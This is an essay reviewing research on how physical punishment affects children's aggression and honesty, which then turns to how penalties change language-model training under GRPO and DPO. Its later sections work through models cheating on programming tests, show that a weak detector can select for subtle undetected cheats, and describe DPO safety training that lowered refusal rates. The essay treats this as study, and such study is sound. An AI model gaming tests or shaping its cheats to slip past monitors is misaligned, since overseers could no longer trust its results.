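Ferguson's meta-analysis of 45 longitudinal studies, which follow the same children over time, gives the clearest estimate of how controlling for earlier behaviour changes the link between physical punishment and later behaviour. Its main outcome is "externalising problems", meaning aggression, rule-breaking and similar behaviour. The correlation between spanking and later externalising problems was 0.14 before adjustment and 0.07 after adjusting for the same problems at the start. For corporal punishment, a broader category that includes acts such as shoving or hitting with an object, the correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.08.

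The association therefore shrinks by half or slightly more. A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a d of about 0.14, which would make the average spanked child worse behaved than about 56% of other children. Part of the fall may be due to the smaller set of samples rather than the adjustment itself, because only 8 of the 19 samples for spanking, and 18 of the 32 for corporal punishment, supplied the data needed for the adjustment.

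Larzelere, Cox and Smith (2010) found similar values in an earlier search, reported in *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking*. Of 14 longitudinal studies that adjusted for initial behaviour, seven combined ordinary spanking with harsher acts such as shaking, or even with name-calling. The other seven found no significant effect, mixed effects or small harmful ones, with standardised coefficients of 0.05 to 0.07. All but one of these seven relied on mothers' reports of the child's behaviour. The exception, a 1997 study by Marjorie Gunnoe and Carrie Mariner, used the children's own reports of their aggression. In that study, spanking predicted less aggression among four- to seven-year-olds and more among eight- to eleven-year-olds.

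*Physical punishment and child outcomes* (Heilmann, Mehay and colleagues, 2021), a review in *The Lancet* co-written by Gershoff, reaches a much more negative conclusion from largely the same kind of evidence. It includes 69 longitudinal studies published since 2002. All but two, which examined later contact with child protection services, took account of the children's initial behaviour or other starting level. Many of the studies used the same survey data, so the reviewers counted each dataset once for each outcome, which left 64 results. Physical punishment predicted worse outcomes in 38 of these, had no significant association in 15 and gave mixed results in 11. It did not predict a better outcome overall in any study. It predicted an increase in aggression in five of six independent samples.

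The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ferguson found a very small association. Heilmann and colleagues counted how often an association appears and in which direction, and found it quite consistent, but they state that their review does not take the size of effects into account. Both findings could reflect a tiny but consistent effect, or a bias, since studies that all adjust for earlier behaviour with imperfect questionnaires will tend to err in the same direction.

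Fifteen of the studies in the *Lancet* review used a method that estimates how spanking and behaviour influence each other. Researchers measure both at two or more ages, then calculate how well early behaviour predicts later spanking and how well early spanking predicts later behaviour. In *Hard evidence spanking could lead to health problems antisocial behavior*, Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor describe one such study by Gershoff. Kindergarten children who behaved badly provoked more spanking over time, but spanking also predicted worse behaviour by third grade. This rules out the simplest version of the selection argument, that children's behaviour affects spanking but not the reverse, though some difference between families could still affect both spanking and behaviour.

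#### Matching similar children

Some researchers pair spanked children with unspanked ones who resemble them in many recorded respects, such as family income and earlier behaviour. Heilmann and colleagues cite three studies of this kind. In a US survey of 12,112 families, spanked children's externalising problems increased more between ages five and eight than those of their matches. A Japanese study of 29,182 families also found more behaviour problems. A Colombian study of 1,167 families found smaller gains in cognitive skills among physically punished children. Large samples make these estimates precise, but matching can only account for recorded differences. Two children with the same family income, age and questionnaire score may still differ in how hard they are to manage.

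#### Changes within the same child

Researchers can also compare the same child at different times, checking whether behaviour worsens in periods when parents spank more than usual. This controls for everything about the child and family that stays constant, including temperament. In the two studies of this kind in the *Lancet* review, increases in physical punishment were associated with increases in behaviour problems or aggression. Dolan mentions a Purdue University analysis of yearly data on children aged six to eight in Tennessee and Indiana, which suggested instead that infrequent spanking by hand might reduce defiance.

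The method does not easily account for causes that change over time. If a child's parents separate, for example, spanking and misbehaviour may both rise that year even if neither affects the other.

#### Siblings and twins

Comparing siblings would remove many of the differences between households, and comparing identical twins would also remove genetic differences. Heilmann and colleagues discuss three quasi-experimental methods, but neither comparison is among them. Sibling comparisons would still have the selection problem, since parents may spank the more difficult child more often.

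#### Trials of parenting programmes

The only randomised evidence on long-term effects is indirect, and comes from trials of programmes that lead parents to spank less. The *Lancet* review cites two. In both, the reductions in physical punishment caused by the programme predicted improvements in children's behaviour. This is some of the better evidence for a causal effect, because families were randomly assigned to the programme. However, the parents who then stopped spanking were not randomly selected, and programmes change other things as well. One of the two studies looked at Head Start, a US preschool programme, and examined changes in how much parents read to their children as well as changes in spanking. Children might behave better because of the reading, or because of preschool itself.

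### The argument over what remains

Diana Baumrind, Robert Larzelere and Philip Cowan argued in an early critique, published in 2002, that the effect sizes in Gershoff's meta-analysis were inflated because they came from simple correlations. Ferguson gives the example of Gunnoe and Mariner, who reported correlations of 0.15 and 0.19 between spanking and later problems. These entered Gershoff's averages as effect sizes of 0.30 and 0.39. Yet after adjusting for other differences, Gunnoe and Mariner concluded that "for most children, claims that spanking teaches aggression seem unfounded." A meta-analysis of simple correlations could find a significant effect even if that effect disappeared in every study after such adjustments.

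Gershoff replied that too few studies had controlled for other variables in a comparable way, and hoped that later meta-analyses would be able to do so. She had also stated in the original review that its results couldn't identify punishment as the cause of any outcome except immediate compliance. Much of the later research responds to this exchange, so the *Lancet* review could draw mainly on studies that adjusted for starting levels.

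Critics now accept that a small association usually survives adjustment but dispute that spanking causes it. Ferguson found that harsh verbal punishment and arbitrary, inconsistent discipline each had an adjusted correlation of 0.08 with externalising problems, about the same as physical punishment. The harm may therefore come from harsh parenting in general, or all three may be common responses to a difficult child. A reanalysis by Larzelere, Cox and Smith makes the second explanation more plausible. According to Ferguson, they found that spanking looked little more harmful than grounding or even psychotherapy. Few people believe that therapy makes children antisocial, so the statistical method probably did not remove the effect of the problems that led parents to seek therapy, and it may have failed in the same way for spanking.

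The 2024 meta-analysis used data from 47 studies and 12,727 participants to test how much the result depends on the way researchers adjust for children's initial behaviour. It compared two methods. The first compares the later scores of spanked and unspanked children who started with the same score. This tends to make spanking look harmful, because a first score is imprecise and the spanked children are often more difficult than their score indicates, as in the example of the 400 children. The second subtracts each child's first score from the last and compares the changes. This can make spanking look helpful if parents spank most when a child is going through an unusually bad period, since behaviour at its worst is likely to improve anyway.

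According to PsyPost, spanking appeared slightly harmful with the first method and explained 0.64% of the variation in externalising problems. With the second method, it appeared slightly beneficial and explained less than 0.1%. If these two biases are the main ones, the true average effect lies between the two results and could be zero. I think this is the strongest objection to the causal claim, because the direction of the effect can depend on which of two reasonable calculations is used.

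Supporters of the causal claim point to signs of a dose effect. In five of the seven studies in the *Lancet* review that tested for one, outcomes were worse for children whose parents punished them more often. Selection would produce the same pattern, however, because the most difficult children are spanked the most. The studies of parenting programmes and the comparisons within the same child are harder to dismiss, but there are only a few of them and their results do not all agree.

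The two sides also disagree about whether such a small effect would matter. Ferguson calls correlations of 0.10 or less trivial. That is a reasonable view for a parent worrying about one child, but less so for a government. If 5% of unspanked children are aggressive enough to need help, and spanking itself raises aggression by 0.14 standard deviations, the share among spanked children would be about 6.6%. Heilmann and colleagues report that caregivers regularly use physical punishment on 250 million children aged two to four, so the extra 1.6 percentage points would amount to 4 million children.

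### Harsh, ordinary or any physical punishment

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary physical punishment, although the popular claim is usually about harsh punishment. Gershoff's 2002 review excluded studies that included acts likely to cause severe injury, but 16% of the studies it reviewed counted hitting with an object as physical punishment. More than two thirds of the studies measured how often parents punished, while only 9% measured severity alone. Their results therefore mostly compare frequent with infrequent punishment, and provide little evidence about how the effects of harsh and mild punishment differ.

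In 2016, Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor narrowed the definition of spanking to an open-handed hit on the behind or limbs. According to Scientific American's *What Science Says—and Doesn't—about Spanking*, they still found an association with negative outcomes, both in surveys taken at one time and in studies that followed children. This only partly answers the objection that beatings had inflated the earlier results, because in many surveys researchers simply ask parents whether they "spank", and some parents who say yes also do worse things that they aren't asked about.

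Severity probably matters. A 2005 meta-analysis by Larzelere and Brett Kuhn found worse outcomes for overly severe punishment than for other kinds of discipline. *Physical punishment of children by US parents* summarises the meta-analysis's more favourable conclusion, that an open-handed swat may be effective for children aged two to six when other discipline has failed. Ferguson adds that spanking under these conditions had better outcomes than 10 of 13 alternatives.

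The child's age may also matter. In Ferguson's adjusted results, spanking had a correlation of 0.06 with externalising problems in children under seven, which was not statistically significant, and 0.12 in those aged seven to eleven. The 2024 meta-analysis also found slightly worse results for older children. Physical punishment may harm older children more, or parents who still spank a ten-year-old may be dealing with more serious problems.

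The evidence that punished children become less obedient later is weaker than the evidence that they become more aggressive. The claim about obedience rests largely on the 2002 figure for moral internalisation, which comes mostly from studies that measured punishment and behaviour at the same time. In 2016 Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor found no gain in long-term compliance, but this does not show a loss. None of the five longitudinal studies of helpfulness and social competence in the *Lancet* review found an overall effect in either direction. Experiments on whether children obey a rule when left alone test the claim more directly.

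Nearly all of the long-term evidence comes from the United States, including 60 of the 68 articles in the *Lancet* review, and 23 of the review's studies used the same survey. Gershoff warned against applying her 2002 results to punishments such as time-out or the loss of privileges. She thought that parents who never punished would probably see more disobedience.

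## How punished children behave when no adult is watching

To find out whether a child has accepted a rule, researchers can leave the child alone with a temptation and watch through a hidden camera or a one-way mirror, so that the child thinks nobody can see. This method tests lasting obedience more directly than the figure for moral internalisation in Gershoff's 2002 review. For ethical reasons, researchers only threaten punishment in these experiments, and the best-known study of severe punishment compares two existing schools.

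### The forbidden-toy experiments

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested 22 children aged about four at the Harvard Preschool. The experimenter showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a steam shovel, and ranked them by asking the child to choose from each of the ten possible pairs. He then put the child's second favourite on a table, said he had to run an errand, and told the child to play with anything except that toy.

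In the mild threat, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the toy. In the severe threat, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was "just a baby". He watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, then returned and repeated the ranking. Each child heard both threats, about 45 days apart, and half heard the severe one first.

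No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, so the experiment can't show which threat produces more obedience. It measured how much the children still liked the toy:

| Condition | Liked it more | No change | Liked it less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken away | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The last row comes from a later session with 11 of the same children, in which the experimenter simply took the toy with him. Children tended to like the toy more after this too, perhaps because they had tired of the other four. The severe threat therefore probably had no effect on how much children liked the toy, whereas the mild threat made eight children like it less.

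Aronson and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two beliefs that don't fit together. A child who wants a toy but isn't playing with it needs a reason. A severe threat is an obvious reason, but a mild one hardly seems enough, so the child finds another, such as that the toy isn't much good. BC Open Textbooks' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* uses the experiment to illustrate a different theory, self-perception, in which people infer what they like from what they do. Both theories predict the same result, and neither requires the child to agree with the rule. The explanation applies only to threats that work, because a child who ignores a mild threat has no obedience to explain.

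The effect may not have lasted. When the children returned after about 45 days, five of the 11 who had first heard the mild threat ranked the toy lower than before, compared with two of the 11 who had first heard the severe one. That difference was not statistically significant.

Jonathan Freedman measured behaviour instead of liking in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He forbade primary-school boys to play with a very desirable toy robot, under either a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Nearly all of them obeyed. Several weeks later, the boys who had obeyed got another chance to play with it, with the threat removed. About a third of the mildly threatened boys did, compared with about three quarters of the severely threatened. The experimenter had stayed in the room with other boys during the first session, and the severity of the threat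 made little difference to whether they played with the robot later. This fits dissonance theory, since an adult's presence is reason enough to leave a toy alone.

Freedman's result is the one most often used to argue that obedience produced by severe threats doesn't last. But each group had only about 20 boys, so the difference of roughly 40 percentage points has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. Playing with the robot in the second session also wasn't clearly disobedient, because the threat was gone and a boy could reasonably think the ban no longer applied.

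In 1973, Mark Lepper tested whether the effect carried over to a different rule. Children first obeyed a ban on playing with a toy, backed by either a mild or a severe threat. Weeks later, they played a game in which they could win a prize by falsifying their scores, and those who had heard the mild threat cheated less than those who had heard the severe one. If the result is reliable, it is more impressive than Freedman's, because losing interest in a toy would not make a child more honest about a score. The child would have to draw a broader conclusion, such as "I am someone who follows rules".

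Other psychologists repeated the toy-ranking experiment in the 1960s with broadly similar results, but there seems to be no large modern replication of Freedman's or Lepper's work. Dissonance theory, the theory behind these experiments, has since failed one large test in adults. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported an experiment run in 39 laboratories, in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that students who feel they chose to write the essay will change their minds more than students told to write it, but the two groups did not clearly differ. This is a reason not to put much weight on an explanation that rests on a few small experiments, though it doesn't refute the findings in children.

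### Lying at a punitive school

Researchers usually study children's lies with a guessing game. A child sits facing away from an adult and guesses what a toy is from its sound. The adult then puts a new toy behind the child, says not to peek and leaves the room. The adult later returns and asks whether the child peeked. Philip Trum reports in McGill University's *Reporter* that 82% of children in one of the psychologist Victoria Talwar's studies looked within ten seconds, and 74% of those who looked lied about it. Children under seven usually can't keep the lie going. Trum describes a child who denies looking, then identifies the toy as a red dog and explains, "Because I saw it!"

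Talwar and Kang Lee used this game in 2011 with 84 children aged three and four at two West African schools. The children lived in the same neighbourhood and had similar cognitive scores. According to *Punitive environments encourage children to tell lies* (2018), staff at one school slapped, beat or pinched children for offences as small as forgetting a pencil. Judging from the school's logs, children saw about 40 such punishments a day. The other school used reprimands, time-outs and visits to the principal.

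Children from the two schools were equally likely to peek, but 94% of the peekers from the punitive school lied about it, compared with about 55% from the other school. When the adult asked what the toy was, almost 70% from the punitive school claimed not to know or deliberately guessed wrong, compared with 17% from the other school. Only the punitive school's children lied unusually often for their age. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* gives typical lying rates in such games as about 35% at age three and 90% at age five.

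A teacher who relied on asking children whether they had peeked would wrongly conclude that pupils at the punitive school were far better behaved. Suppose that 80% of the children at each school peek. At the milder school, 36% of all the children would admit it, about seven times the share at the punitive school, where about 5% would.

The gap in lying is too large to be explained by which children happened to take part. But the study compared only two schools, so anything else that differs between them could be responsible. Parents who choose a school with beatings may also hit their children at home, or value obedience to adults more. McGill University describes a companion study of 63 slightly older children at two West African schools with the same contrast in discipline. That study linked the punitive school to problems with verbal intelligence and with executive function, the ability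 to plan and control one's behaviour. If children at such schools differ in several ways, it is hard to tell which difference leads to the lying. Testing more children at the same two schools wouldn't help with this, so a better study would test a few children at each of twenty schools.

The children at the punitive school may also have found the experimenter more threatening, since a strange adult asking about a broken rule might well seem about to hit them. In that case, the study shows how these children respond to a threatening adult, and they might be no more dishonest than other children with someone they trust. Carol Church of the University of Florida reports that Talwar and Lee themselves attributed the lies to a learned fear of physical punishment.

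### Threats of punishment and appeals to honesty

In a later experiment, *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015), Talwar, Cindy Arruda and Sarah Yachison could assign children at random because they varied only what an adult said. They tested 372 children aged four to eight. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work* (2014) reports that 251 of the children peeked and 167 of those lied.

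The adult spoke to the children after they had peeked but before asking about it. Half of them heard that they would be in trouble if they had peeked, and half that the adult would not be cross. Some then heard that telling the truth would please the adult (an external appeal), some that it was the right thing to do (an internal appeal), and the rest heard no appeal. *Punitive environments encourage children to tell lies* gives these approximate rates of lying among the peekers:

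| | Threat of trouble | Reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No appeal | 87% | 87% |
| Internal appeal | 86% | 45% |
| External appeal | 61% | 35% |

The threat made no difference by itself, but it weakened the external appeal and made the internal appeal ineffective. If the peekers were spread evenly, each group has about 42 children, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points. The threat's 41-point effect on the internal appeal is well outside that margin, but its 26-point effect on the external appeal is only just outside it.

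The adult in the 2015 experiment threatened trouble for peeking, not for lying, and didn't punish anyone. The threat came too late to affect whether the children peeked, so the experiment tested their honesty, not their obedience. People often misdescribe it as a study of punishment for lying. McGill's headline says that punishing children for lying doesn't work, and Brock University's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children’s lying* (2024) quotes the psychologist Angela Evans as saying that earlier studies found that punishing lies increases lying.

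The distinction between punishing the act and punishing the lie matters because the two should have opposite effects. Let P be the punishment for peeking, L the extra punishment for lying about it, and q the chance that the adult sees through the lie. Confessing costs P, while lying costs q × (P + L) on average, so lying is the cheaper choice whenever

q < P ÷ (P + L)

If L is 2 and P is 1, a child does better by lying only when the adult catches fewer than a third of lies. If P rises to 8, the child does better by lying even when the adult catches almost 80% of them. A child who expects a beating for forgetting a pencil risks little more by lying about it, which fits the results from the two schools.

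But the arithmetic doesn't explain all of the lying. When the adult promised not to be cross, P was supposedly zero and children should have gained nothing by lying, yet 87% of the peekers who heard only this promise still lied. They may not have believed the promise, or may have been embarrassed.

Two recent studies in Singapore followed children over time. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) reports that in the first, of 302 families, harsh punishment such as slapping at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at age eight, while the other two forms of parental control studied, discipline and ignoring, did not predict an increase. In the second, of 479 families, children whose fathers were stricter and more controlling at age four and a half were more likely to cheat in a dart game at age six. These studies cover many more households than Talwar and Lee's, but they have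 the same selection problem as the research on aggression. In the first study, deceptive behaviour at age eight also predicted harsher punishment at nine, so dishonest children also seem to provoke punishment.

### Certainty and severity in research on crime

Criminologists have studied the chance of being caught separately from the severity of the sentence, and in far larger populations. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) reviews this research and concludes that the threat of punishment often influences behaviour, and that the most important factor is how likely people think they are to be punished. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* also reports that certainty deters more than severity.

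A 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 20% chance of five years both average out at one year, so it is not obvious in advance that the second would deter more crime. A likely reason is that the extra years of the longer sentence come far in the future, and people tempted to commit a crime may give them little thought. *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a brief from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that favours this approach, points out how unlikely punishment is in the United States. Police clear 59% of homicides, usually by making an arrest, and often under 15% of property crimes. The brief's main evidence is that hiring more police officers prevents crime, apparently because potential offenders see them and not because the officers make more arrests for serious crimes.

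Research on prison more directly addresses how punishment changes the person punished. A 2009 review by Daniel Nagin, Francis Cullen and Cheryl Lero Jonson, quoted by the National Institute of Justice, found that imprisonment has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. They warned that the evidence was not firm enough to guide policy. They compared prison with milder sentences such as probation, so the finding is about severity and doesn't show that punishment itself is useless.

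The crime research and the toy experiments are both evidence against severe punishment, but they suggest different alternatives. More police reduce crime by making people expect to be caught, so they don't deter behaviour that people are sure nobody will discover. Mild threats are supposed to work in that situation by changing what the child wants, but the evidence comes from 22 preschoolers whose obedience never differed, Freedman's groups of about 20 boys and Lepper's experiment. The finding that expected punishment discourages confession is better supported, because it comes from a randomised experiment with 251 children who had something to confess. None of the experiments punished children and then measured whether they obeyed the same rule when alone, so there is no direct test of the claim that harsh punishment makes children less obedient later.

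## What a penalty does inside a language model

Psychologists can see what a child does after a punishment but not what the punishment changed in the child. This change is easier to study in language models, because developers know the exact rule that turns a penalty into a change in the model's weights. For a model with a few possible answers, anyone can work out the result with a calculator. A penalty usually makes the penalised answer rarer, and the probability it loses goes to other answers. Whether those answers are better depends on what the detector catches, how common each answer already was, and how similar the answers are to one another.

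### From rewards to probabilities

A language model doesn't store probabilities directly. It computes a raw score, z, for each possible output, and a formula called the softmax function converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) ÷ [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …]

Here p_j is the probability of output j. Adding 0.7 to an output's raw score roughly doubles its odds against every other output. Real models apply the softmax to one word or word fragment at a time, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if a whole answer counts as a single output.

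Reinforcement learning adjusts the raw scores to increase the average reward. Suppose z_j rises by a tiny amount d. Then p_j rises by d × p_j × (1 − p_j), and the probability of each other output k falls by d × p_j × p_k. Multiplying each change by that output's reward and adding them all up gives the change in the average reward:

d × p_j × (r_j − average reward)

The difference between an output's reward and the average is called its advantage, A_j. Training moves each raw score in proportion to how much the move would help, so the expected change in one step is

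change in z_j = η × p_j × (A_j − Ā)

where η sets the size of the step. Ā is the average advantage, which is zero if the average reward is exact.

The raw scores of outputs with above-average rewards therefore rise, and the scores of common outputs change faster than those of rare ones because common outputs turn up more often in training. If all outputs earn the same reward and developers subtract 1 from the reward for one output, its raw score falls by η × p × (1 − p). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for single words and shows that the raw score of every other word rises in proportion to its current probability. The fall is largest when p is 0.5 and about 25 times smaller when p is 0.99, so a penalty is slow to change an answer that the model nearly always gives.

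### When a penalty is just a smaller reward

The expected update depends only on the differences between rewards, not on whether they are above or below zero. Subtracting the same amount from every reward lowers the average by that amount too, so every advantage stays the same. Developers could give honest answers 1 and cheats 0, or honest answers 0 and cheats −1, or 11 and 10, and the expected update would be identical. Penalising cheats by 1 therefore has the same expected effect as rewarding honest answers by 1 more.

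GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so the size of the penalty cancels out if the group contains only two levels of reward. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting weights, which depend only on the share of good answers. In a group of eight with two bad answers, each bad answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each good one 0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100.

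The size of the penalty matters when there are three levels of reward. Suppose an honest solution earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and a cheat that passes the tests earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.5. On a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly, a group might contain four cheats and four failures. The cheats earn 0.5, which is above the group's average of 0.25, so training makes cheating more likely even though the detector caught every case. For training to make cheating less likely here, the penalty has to be larger than 1, the reward a cheat would earn without it.

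If every answer in a group receives the same penalty, the model learns nothing from that group. Each reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage becomes 0 ÷ 0, as *Predictable GRPO* (2026) points out. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on mathematics problems, with eight answers per group, in which 59% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. The problem is worst for established habits. If a model cheats 95% of the time and its answers are independent, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain only cheating answers, and a flat penalty on those answers will have no effect.

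Grading the penalty would keep the answers from being exactly equal, but it causes a different problem. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), training collapsed over thousands of steps when penalties varied with the length of wrong answers, but stayed stable when penalties were all-or-nothing. This happens partly because the standard deviation of the rewards is small when every answer in a group is wrong, and dividing by it turns slight differences in length into large advantages. Penalties based on a detector's suspicion score could have the same effect. If every answer in a group is a cheat, and half score 0.90 and half 0.92, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and the model becomes more likely to produce the slightly less suspicious cheats.

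### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a model can answer a programming task in three ways. It gives an honest solution with probability 0.20, an obvious cheat with probability 0.50 and a subtle cheat with probability 0.30. All three pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and η is 2.

A poor detector catches only the obvious cheat, and the developers subtract 1 from its reward. The average reward is now 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5 for the honest solution, −0.5 for the obvious cheat and 0.5 for the subtle one. Multiplying these by η and by the probabilities changes the raw scores by +0.2, −0.5 and +0.3. With a better detector that catches both cheats, the average reward is 0.2, and the raw scores change by +0.32, −0.20 and −0.12. Putting the new raw scores through the softmax gives these probabilities, which are rounded:

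| | Honest | Obvious cheat | Subtle cheat | All cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the penalty | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| Penalty on the obvious cheat only | 0.256 | 0.318 | 0.425 | 0.744 |
| Penalty on both cheats | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.280 | 0.710 |

The better detector reduces total cheating more, but anyone who counted only obvious cheating would prefer the poor detector, which cut it to 0.318, compared with 0.431 for the better one. Obvious cheating falls more slowly under the better detector because penalising the subtle cheat too lowers the average reward, bringing it closer to the obvious cheat's reward.

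After many steps the two detectors differ much more:

| Steps | Obvious cheat, poor detector | All cheating, poor detector | Obvious cheat, better detector | All cheating, better detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.744 | 0.431 | 0.710 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.722 | 0.082 | 0.151 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.83 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |

After five steps, obvious cheating is almost equally rare under both detectors, but the model with the poor detector cheats nearly five times as often overall. Its total cheating falls to a minimum of about 0.71 after three steps, then rises, passing its original level of 0.80 some time after the twentieth step. The honest solution and the subtle cheat have the same advantage throughout, but the subtle cheat started more common, so its raw score rises faster, and the honest solution would disappear if training went on forever. The same penalty would eventually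 have made the model almost entirely honest if the honest solution had started as the more common of the two.

Developers often add a term to the training objective that keeps the model close to its starting point, and this changes the long-run result. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, restate a known formula for where such training ends:

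final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. With β at 0.25, a penalty of 1 divides an answer's odds against the unpenalised answers by about 55. The poor detector then leaves obvious cheating at 2% and total cheating at 61%. The β term prevents the subtle cheat from replacing the honest solution, but the ratio of subtle cheats to honest solutions stays at its original three to two however large the penalty is. The better detector reduces total cheating to 7%.

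### The squeezing effect

In the example, the model itself produced the penalised answers. Developers also train models on answers from elsewhere, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They supply pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training widens the gap between their probabilities without using a reward. Lowering the rejected answer's probability is not strictly a penalty, but both are negative updates, meaning training steps that make an output less likely.

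A rejected answer from another source may be one that the model would almost never give. In reinforcement learning, the factor p_j would make the update for such an answer tiny. DPO lacks that factor, because the answer is in the training data however unlikely the model is to produce it.

Suppose a model has four possible outputs with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01, and a negative update of this kind, again with η at 2, pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are about 0.77, 0.16, 0.07 and 0.0005. The most likely output gains 0.17, nearly all of it from the two middle outputs, which nobody rejected, because the rejected output started with a probability of only 0.01. If the model had instead sampled its own outputs and received a penalty of 1 whenever it produced the last one, the expected update would have raised the top output only from 0.600 to 0.602.

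Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that the rejected output always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains. Among the rest, likely outputs usually gain and unlikely ones usually lose. The effect is stronger when probability is already concentrated on one output, and when the rejected output was already unlikely.

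They then looked for the effect in real language models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected ones. DPO made nearly all of these less likely, sometimes even the preferred answers. The lost probability went to whichever word was already most likely at each point, and the log probability of a sequence of these words rose from −113 to −63. The most likely words don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift may explain why some models start to repeat phrases after such training.

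Their remedy was to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely, so lowering their probability does less damage. After four passes through the data, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. But *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) later found, in a comparison on one small model, that this extra training did not stop the preferred answers from losing probability. The results are compatible, because a model can write better answers while the particular answers in its training data become less likely.

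Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes squeezing to poorly applied negative updates, not to negative updates in general. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process both images and text. It attributes the problem to unregulated negative updates on "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already gives a low probability.

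### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing depends on how likely each output already is. Similarity between outputs also matters, because they share the same weights, so an update aimed at one answer changes others too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which DPO widened the gap between the preferred and rejected answers but made both less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, but it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

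In one set of experiments, researchers gave a model prompts asking whether it agreed with a statement, and trained it on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −1). The first number is positive because "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No", so the push also moves the model towards "Yes". Real models use thousands of numbers per word, but Razin and colleagues prove that words gain probability according to how well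 they line up with this difference.

The same thing happened when the researchers trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, which both models already did most of the time. They had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt in a collection, and a separate model judged which answers were refusals. If only one answer was a refusal, the researchers marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

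| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell similarly on prompts the researchers had held back. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers being compared were refusals, so most of the training was much like preferring "No" to "Never". Lowering the probability of the slightly worse refusal also lowered the probability of the better one, and some of that probability went to answers that complied.

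To test this explanation, Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair were, and kept only the 5% of pairs that differed most. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. The experiment used small models and a dataset that contained mostly near-duplicates. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often works well for general instruction following, where displacement may usually be harmless.

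The number of examples seems to matter too. When Kim and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. When they did the same with a whole set of pairs, many preferred answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities between answers to different prompts, which cause an update meant for one answer to affect another.

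### Negative updates in GRPO

GRPO avoids the worst squeezing because it pushes down answers the model itself produced, which are rarely very unlikely, but it does not avoid displacement. Deng, Ren and their co-authors had three small models write eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question they applied a single GRPO update, measured how the probability of the right answers changed, and then restored the original weights. On some questions the right answers became less likely or barely gained. When they removed the negative updates, the right answers usually gained much more.

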